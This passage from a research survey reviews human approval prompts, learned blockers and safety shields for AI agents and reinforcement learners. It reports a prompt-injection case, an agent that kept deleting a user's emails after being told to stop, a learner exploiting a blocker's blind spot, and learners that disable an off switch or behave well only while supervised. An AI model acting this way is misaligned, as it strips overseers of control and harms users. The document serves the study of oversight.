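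*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why understanding is a separate step. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem. Schneider's two-state monitor, which remembers whether a program has read a file, would have stopped this message, but it would also have stopped every harmless message sent after a file was read.

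Even a correct refusal may not stop an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, because nothing outside the agent enforced the instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user denies a request.

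How long a person has to decide depends on their role. A system that needs approval before it acts can wait, though this delays its work, but a person who watches and interrupts has to finish every step of intervening before the harm occurs. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's work. At those rates, 200 prompts would take between 54 minutes and more than two hours.

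### Blocking in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment on human blocking, using the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of two authors watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

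In Pong, the catastrophe was entering the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. The blocker scored each action and stopped any whose score exceeded a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, even if this meant blocking some harmless actions.

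Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the learned blocker oversaw them, the learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong blocker also worked on other learners, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At the lower rate, there would still be about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

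An earlier Road Runner blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where a learner can earn more points than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

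Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes finding and correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, and retrained the blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The people who made the labels had favourable conditions, since they had chosen the rule themselves and were watching a slowed-down game, but their errors still raised the death rate. The learner also kept exploring for hours after the people had stopped watching, and the reward encouraged it to take actions the blocker missed.

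Keeping the people in place for longer would have taken a lot of their time. Saunders and colleagues' formula, C = t × ρ × N, gave 110 days for a Pong learner that already avoids the zone. Even at the assumed human limit of 0.1 seconds per observation, the job would take two weeks without a break. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, they estimated at least a year of watching.

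Researchers have suggested lowering ρ, the number of observations per catastrophe, with a learner that seeks out catastrophes early. Having people explain why an action is dangerous could lower N, the number of examples the blocker needs.

### Learned blockers built on language models

Some newer blockers use a language model that can already interpret commands, so developers can give it written instructions instead of training it on a person's blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. It has more than twenty rules in ordinary language, covering actions such as deleting stored data in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. The model has to interpret these rules and may do so wrongly, so they are not a formal specification.

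The blocker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It first runs a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reasons about the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

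With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Using written instructions spares developers much of the work of collecting training examples, but they still have few examples for measuring how well the blocker works.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the blocker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The company says the blocker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

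### The planted-command study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large test of human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

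The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The learned blocker stopped 937 of the same set of commands (89%) and missed only 6 that a tester caught. The sample puts the testers' underlying refusal rate between about 12% and 16%.

The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Approval fatigue" usually refers to this decline, but it explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed about 83% even near the start.

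In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect approver would do the same if 3% of the requests were bad, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. This is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous plan, though, because they may reject plans just because they want the work done differently.

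The study has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Each saw only one planted command, so the results cannot show whether some people are reliably better than others. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and published the study to explain why it was making that product the default. The study compared people with a learned blocker, so it provides no evidence about how a formal shield would have performed.

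Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the learned blocker. This partly answers the objection about test environments. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

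Outside testers have examined the blocker more than the human result. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the blocker with synthetic cases, and the blocker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded with the blocker running. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the blocker, so this result is mostly evidence of the models' own resistance.

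The programmer Simon Willison found the result about human approvers convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) noted that the blocker let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He doubted that any version could stop an agent from downloading a malicious package while following a project's setup instructions.

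### Tired watchers and rare dangers

Psychologists have studied similar failures since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews experiments in which people watch for occasional signals, as a radar operator or safety driver does. In 1948, Norman Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

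Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. It assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of internal evidence, which is higher on average for real signals. Sensitivity is

d′ = (average evidence for signals − average evidence for other events) / standard deviation.

The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a signal. Suppose d′ is 2 and the criterion lies halfway between the average evidence for signals and the average for other events. The observer then detects 84% of signals and raises a false alarm for 16% of other events. If the observer becomes more reluctant and raises the criterion to the average for signals, detections fall to 50% and false alarms to 2%. If sensitivity (d′) instead drops to 1 and the criterion stays at its original position, detections also fall to 50%, but false alarms remain at 16%.

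An observer who stops looking part of the time detects less and raises fewer false alarms. The same is true of someone who sometimes clicks "approve" without reading the prompt, and a clearer prompt will not help when they don't read it. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused harmless commands, so we cannot use its figures to distinguish between these explanations.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the decline in vigilance over time is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but that researchers still disagree about its cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that the decline does not always occur, and that tasks can worsen it by demanding too much or too little.

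People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. As a policy improves, its dangerous actions become rarer and therefore harder for the approver to catch.

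Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed, including forcing them to wait before answering. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the real trials. When they mixed 50 extra trials, each containing a T, into 250 real ones and revealed the planted T's position after each answer, the students found more of the real targets and raised few false alarms. Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

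Planting targets could also work for permission prompts, but the benefit was narrow. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, detection of each kind improved with how often they had planted it. Planted commands that delete files might therefore teach approvers to notice deletions without helping them notice dangers nobody thought to plant. Catching such unforeseen dangers is a main reason for having a human approver.

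Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public followed wrong AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy. Developers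 working on their own code might also do better than Anthropic's paid testers.

However, expertise does not always protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

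### Clearer requests

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer bad actions when prompts are more informative. They split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different display. The volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
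|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts had an estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the benefit may be zero. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

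The consequence display also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations. A person who trusts the display is unlikely to notice a violation it leaves out.

Better displays can increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped 12 test participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

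Active checking can give the same false reassurance. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

Warnings improved detection more, but from a very low starting point. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. With a static notice, participants noticed a risk in 8.6% of cases. This rose to 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

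Alerts helped more when people could easily check the result. Detection rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel plans. Some participants who noticed nothing said the warnings made them trust the system more, because they saw the warnings as a sign of good safeguards.

### Fewer requests

Another proposal is to ask people for approval less often, so that they can give each request more attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

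Yan tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. In another, a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the user for review, including all 7 that overreached. The group that reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and the group that reviewed only 10 blocked 53.9%.

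Removing nearly half of the prompts, none of them important, therefore brought no improvement. Participants did spend longer on each remaining prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. But the whole session involved only two or three minutes of decisions, so there was little fatigue to relieve, and the result might be different over a full working day.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Approval prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but participants approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to review every action.

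In this group, 60% of all overreach went ahead, even counting what the "never" rules blocked, so the result cannot be explained by the rules having already removed the requests that people would have refused. Yan added participants to this group later, so recruitment was not fully random. The people who wrote rules may also have taken each prompt as a sign that their safeguard was working, as some of Li and colleagues' participants did with warnings, but the study did not test this.

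People caught a much larger share of bad requests in these tests than in Anthropic's, where they stopped 13.6% of the planted commands. Even with the shortest prompts, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests. But bad requests were also far more common, making up half of the total in that study and 7 of 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among what could be 50 or more others. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may not fully explain the gap. Still, the higher figures probably overstate how well people would do with an agent that seldom misbehaves.

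Some studies that reduce the number of approval requests measure convenience more than safety. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation to minimise the expected time for a task, including time spent redoing work after an error. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The pauses are useful for correcting ordinary mistakes, but a check several steps after an irreversible action cannot undo it.

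*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated how approval prompts affect security, assuming that each prompt makes the human more likely to approve the next one. Reducing the number of prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered, and the ranking of the approval policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire.

A system can also limit the damage from a careless "yes". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The system tested there, ConLeash, restricts each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas an ordinary "Always Allow" grants unlimited use of the tool. Users can still approve a bad action without reading the prompt.

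## How blocking and approval change what a policy learns

When a gate blocks an action, a policy that is still training learns from what happens next. It may learn to avoid the dangerous action, to rely on the gate, or to get around it. The outcome depends largely on how developers record the intervention in the training data and which learning algorithm they use.

### Which action gets the credit

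Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves one of these estimates towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. An override complicates this because the environment receives a different action from the one the policy proposed.

Suppose the policy proposes "open" when the water tank holds 95 litres, the shield sends "closed", and the policy receives a good reward because the heater used little energy. Developers can then do any of the following:

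- Credit the proposed action. The estimate for "open" rises, so the policy learns that asking to open the valve at 95 litres does no harm. That is true only while the shield is there.
- Credit the executed action. The estimate for "closed" rises, and the estimate for "open" stays at its starting value. If that value is high, the policy may keep proposing "open".
- Penalise the proposed action. The estimate for "open" falls, and the policy learns to avoid it without the tank ever overflowing.

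Alshiekh and colleagues combine these options in a learner that always credits the executed action with the reward and gives the proposed action either a penalty or the same reward. The learner updates on two actions from a single step, or up to four if the policy submits a ranking of three. They warn that even with penalties, the final policy may choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

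*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action with the reward, because a post-shield otherwise disrupts the association between an action and its reward. Results from Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this advice doesn't suit every algorithm. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from its own policy's recent actions. One task was to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. The researchers trained both algorithms with a safety filter and credited the executed action. The SAC policies lasted all 200 steps even after the filter was removed. The PPO policies lasted 65 steps on average without the filter and triggered about 28 interventions per run with it.

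PPO mastered the same task behind the same filter when training credited the action it proposed instead of the filter's correction. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that PPO explored too little when training credited the corrections. Another likely cause of the difference is that PPO's calculations assume its own policy generated the actions, which is false for any action the filter substituted.

### When training still converges

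A learning algorithm converges if its estimates settle on the correct values. A fixed shield does not prevent convergence, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process (MDP), in which proposing "open" at 95 litres leaves the valve closed. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield if two conditions hold. If the shield picks its substitutes at random, the probabilities must stay constant over time. The learner must also be able to observe the shield's state, unless the environment's state already reveals it. The tank's shield keeps track of how long the valve has held its position, so if the learner saw only the water level, the same proposal at the same level would sometimes work and sometimes not.

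Human approvers are rarely so consistent. In Anthropic's planted-command study, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. Suppose a risky action gains 10 points if the approver allows it and loses 50 if they refuse, while a safe alternative always gains 5. When the approver refuses 17% of the time, the risky action averages −0.2 points, so the safe one is better. When they refuse 5% of the time, the risky action averages 7 points, so it is better. The best policy therefore changes during the session, and the learner's estimates have no fixed values to converge to.

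The same applies to a shield that changes its own strictness, as Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man shield did. Learners can still do well with such a shield, but the convergence argument no longer covers them.

Learning behind a shield can still converge to a good policy, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. If developers train a policy behind a safety filter, credit the reward to the action the policy proposed, add no penalty, and keep the same filter on after training, the filtered policy can in the long run earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

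The proof compares filtered policies with safe policies. The filter lets only safe actions through, so a filtered policy can't get more reward than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy still gets its full reward when filtered. The best achievable reward is therefore the same for both.

The theorem requires a filter that blocks an action only if the action would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. A stricter filter would exclude some safe policies and might reduce reward. The theorem also compares filtered policies only with policies that take no risk at all, so it is consistent with the windy-city drone demonstration, in which tolerating no risk reduced reward.

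Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre before each action to check that the robot could come to a stop. With this filter, the robot never broke the safety rule in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Both filters only approximate the ideal one in the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee the reward result.

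Developers sometimes want a restriction to apply only during training. For example, they might want the best policy for a robot without faults but be training one whose faulty motor makes it likely to break down if it turns right twice in a row. If a gate always blocks an action in some state, the learner never finds out what that action is worth there. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows that a gate can avoid this problem if its decision depends on how the learner reached the state.

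Chen's examples use a grid of 16 cells. Under a rule against moving right twice in a row, the gate blocks "right" in a cell if the learner entered it by moving right, but not if the learner entered it by moving up, so over many runs the learner can still try every action there. A stricter rule allows "right" only after two moves up, so the learner can never move right in the bottom two rows. Chen gives a test that determines in advance whether a rule preserves the unrestricted optimum, but it works only if the environment is deterministic and fully known.

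### Ignoring overrides or evading them

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to keep human interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners still consider the outdoor work more important.

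"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Interruptions can become more and more reliable over time, but they can't be certain from the start, because a learner that an operator always interrupts in some situation would never explore what else it could do there.

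Two classic algorithms differ on this point because they value the next state differently. Both move Q(s, a) towards a target, which is

- r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) for Q-learning, where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′;
- r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for Sarsa, where a′ is the action actually executed in s′.

Q-learning calculates values as if the best action will be taken next, even if an operator is likely to prevent it. Interruptions therefore don't affect the values it eventually learns. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so a state where interruptions are common gets a lower value.

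Orseau and Armstrong show how interruptions can change what a policy learns, using an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the learner can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it can keep earning 1 per step, but an operator may interrupt it and send it back to the first state with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to take 0.9 per step and avoid the state where the operator could interrupt it.

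Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action, a′, from the learner's own policy instead of using the executed action. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any computable deterministic environment, though no real computer could run it. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption. They left open whether algorithms that search directly for a high-scoring policy could also be safely interruptible.

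Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to any kind of override. They add one element to an MDP, a function

P(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s if the learner's policy is π. Because the function can depend on the entire policy, it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in one place before letting it act in another.

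The main example has three states. In the first, the learner chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives −3.

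Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the example, ignoring discounting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, next action drawn from its own policy | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
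| Sarsa, next action as executed | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and the modified Sarsa act as if the supervisor did not exist, and the supervisor stops them nearly every time. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not the present one. It therefore avoids reality, where the supervisor would catch it, but still tries to exploit the flaw if it ends up there. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task instead of exploiting the flaw would average 1.8, more than any of these three.

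The evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward. It found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the reward's flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its poor score, because its failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy's result also bears on the question Orseau and Armstrong left open, since the strategy searches directly for high reward and did adapt to the overrides.

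Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In one of two further tests, a supervisor might stop the learner from moving unless the learner first disabled its off switch. The evolution strategy and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa generally left it alone. In the other test, the learner could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa made the mistake of drinking because they treated the random moves as overrides and ignored them, so they failed to learn that drinking damages their ability to act.

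The results for Q-learning depend on crediting the executed action. If developers record the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it, which Langlois and Everitt note would have kept Q-learning away from the whisky. Developers therefore have good reason to credit executed actions if a person supervises training but will not be there afterwards. Crediting the proposed action is harmless if a shield will stay on permanently, and it fits the theorem of Oh and colleagues. A penalty for interventions encourages any learner to avoid them, either by acting safely or by acting in the overseer's blind spots, if there are any. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the learner found such a blind spot in the learned blocker.

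The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only learners that store their estimates in a table and keep executing every action in every state. A shield that always blocks a dangerous action violates the second condition, so the estimate for that action keeps its starting value. Algorithms with neural networks may behave differently, which has to be tested in experiments.

### Policies that depend on a filter

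Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and tested every policy 100 times with the safety filter and 100 times without it. A policy depends on the filter if it does much worse when the filter is off.

Besides the pendulum, the experiments included a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. It starts 100 to 150 metres away and succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The results below are for PPO with a filter that simulates its backup controller at every step, and with credit assigned to the action the policy proposed.

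| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

In the two-dimensional task, policies trained without a penalty became heavily dependent on the filter, with a 58-point gap between their performance with and without it. Training with a penalty narrowed the gap to 27 points. In the three-dimensional task, policies trained with a penalty did equally well with or without the filter, but comparing them only with the unpenalized two-dimensional policies would be misleading because both the task and the penalty differ. On the pendulum, both kinds of policy succeeded every time, with or without the filter.

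The averages also hide large differences between training runs. Some runs produced a policy that depended on the filter and others did not, though they differed only in random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence and that a penalty makes dependence less likely.

The type of filter mattered as well. When the filter used a safe set that engineers had worked out in advance, policies trained without a penalty relied on it to enforce the speed limits. They docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it, but without it they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, because they had learned to approach fast and brake at the end. With a penalty of only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, violations fell to about one per run and success rose slightly. A test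 for dependence therefore has to count rule violations as well as completed tasks.

Dependence appeared more often with PPO than with SAC. However, SAC hardly learned to dock, with at most 6% success in the two-dimensional task with this second filter, so its docking results provide little evidence about dependence.

A policy's dependence on a filter does no harm if the filter is reliable and the policy will always run behind it. The theorem of Oh and colleagues even assumes that the policy leaves safety to the filter. Dependence becomes dangerous if the filter fails, if developers switch it off to save computing time, or if the person who approved or blocked actions during training has since left.

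### Why shields often speed up learning

Hamilton and colleagues found that the most effective way to train a policy that must work without a filter was to train it without one and penalise violations. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shields helped. They compared shielded and unshielded learners in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded learners never broke the rules, and they tended to learn faster in every task except Seaquest, where the shield made no difference to the score. In the car task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, both kinds of learner found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

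The drone demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggest the same conclusion. In the windy city, learners behind shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded learner. The zero-risk shield gave no such advantage.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Alshiekh and colleagues kept the shield on throughout, so proposing unsafe actions did not hurt a policy's performance. Hamilton and colleagues also tested the policy with the filter off. This difference explains their opposite findings about penalties, because a penalty teaches a policy to avoid unsafe actions by itself, which it needs to do only if the shield will be removed. In the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a shielded learner without penalties found the best path, whereas Hamilton and colleagues found that penalties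 usually helped.

The tasks also differ in how much of their difficulty comes from avoiding danger. In the drone demonstration with a hostile second aircraft, the hard part was avoiding a collision, and the shield handled that. Oh and colleagues observed the same pattern in their two tasks. In one, driving fast around a circle pushed the robot towards the wall, and the filter that simulated a stop made learning substantially faster. In the other, the robot often met no obstacle on its way to the goal, so the filter had fewer mistakes to prevent and saved less time.

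Shielding may also let a policy learn more from each step. The learner that found the best path in the larger grid world ranked three actions at a time, so it could update up to four estimates after an override. Hamilton and colleagues' learners recorded only one action per step. The researchers found that a filter could make learning worse with SAC, an algorithm designed to explore untried actions, because the learner never observed the results of the unsafe actions it would have explored.

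Some of the reported benefits may also come from unfair comparisons. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning methods, they found that some had given the safe learner easier starting positions or had tuned only its settings. Others had let the unsafe learner continue after a crash, so it also had to learn to recover from situations that would be unrecoverable in reality. After they corrected for these differences, almost all the improvements disappeared. Hamilton and colleagues do not name the studies, so their finding is a reason for caution about the field in general, not evidence against any particular experiment.

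Results with the more recent filter from Haroon and colleagues varied by algorithm. Their policies choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and each override during training deducts 100 points. SAC's final policies never triggered the filter on any of the three simulated systems. PPO failed on the simplest system, the pendulum, where it either sent commands as often as possible or kept triggering the filter. Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PPO benefited more from a filter than SAC did.

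The size of the penalty may explain the difference. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms such as SAC, which store past experience and reuse it many times, are better at learning from large, rare penalties. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted only 1 point per intervention on their own pendulum, where a good step earned about 5. The tasks also differed, so neither result shows which algorithm is better suited to training behind a filter.

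### Human corrections as training data

A learner whose action is blocked finds out only that one choice was wrong. A person who takes over the controls also shows it what to do instead, and robotics researchers increasingly use these corrections as training data.

The simplest method is imitation. A policy trained on complete demonstrations learns what a person did in the situations that person encountered. A small error may then put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further errors are more likely. In human-gated imitation, the robot follows its own policy while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Developers add the corrections to the training data and retrain the policy. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) explains that this concentrates human effort on the situations where the policy is most likely to fail.

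That survey describes two ways to get more out of each correction. IntervenGen starts from a few human interventions and automatically generates further corrections around the same failures. CR-DAgger is for tasks with sustained contact, such as inserting a part. It lets the operator nudge the robot while the policy keeps running, and trains an additional policy to learn these adjustments.

Developers can also combine corrections with reinforcement learning, so that the robot can improve on what the person showed it. In HIL-SERL, the usual baseline in recent work, an operator corrects a real robot while a variant of SAC trains on the robot's experience. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests why this combination is sensible. Like the modified Sarsa, SAC estimates the value of the next state with an action drawn from its own policy. If developers record the operator's corrections as the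 executed actions, SAC should learn what works without an operator's help, although the proofs do not extend to neural networks.

Two studies from June 2026 report improvements on earlier methods of this kind, each on five tasks with a real robot arm. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which uses corrections to learn which stretches of behaviour the operator prefers. The tasks ranged from pressing a button to assembly.

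| Average over five tasks | Earlier method | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success after training | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

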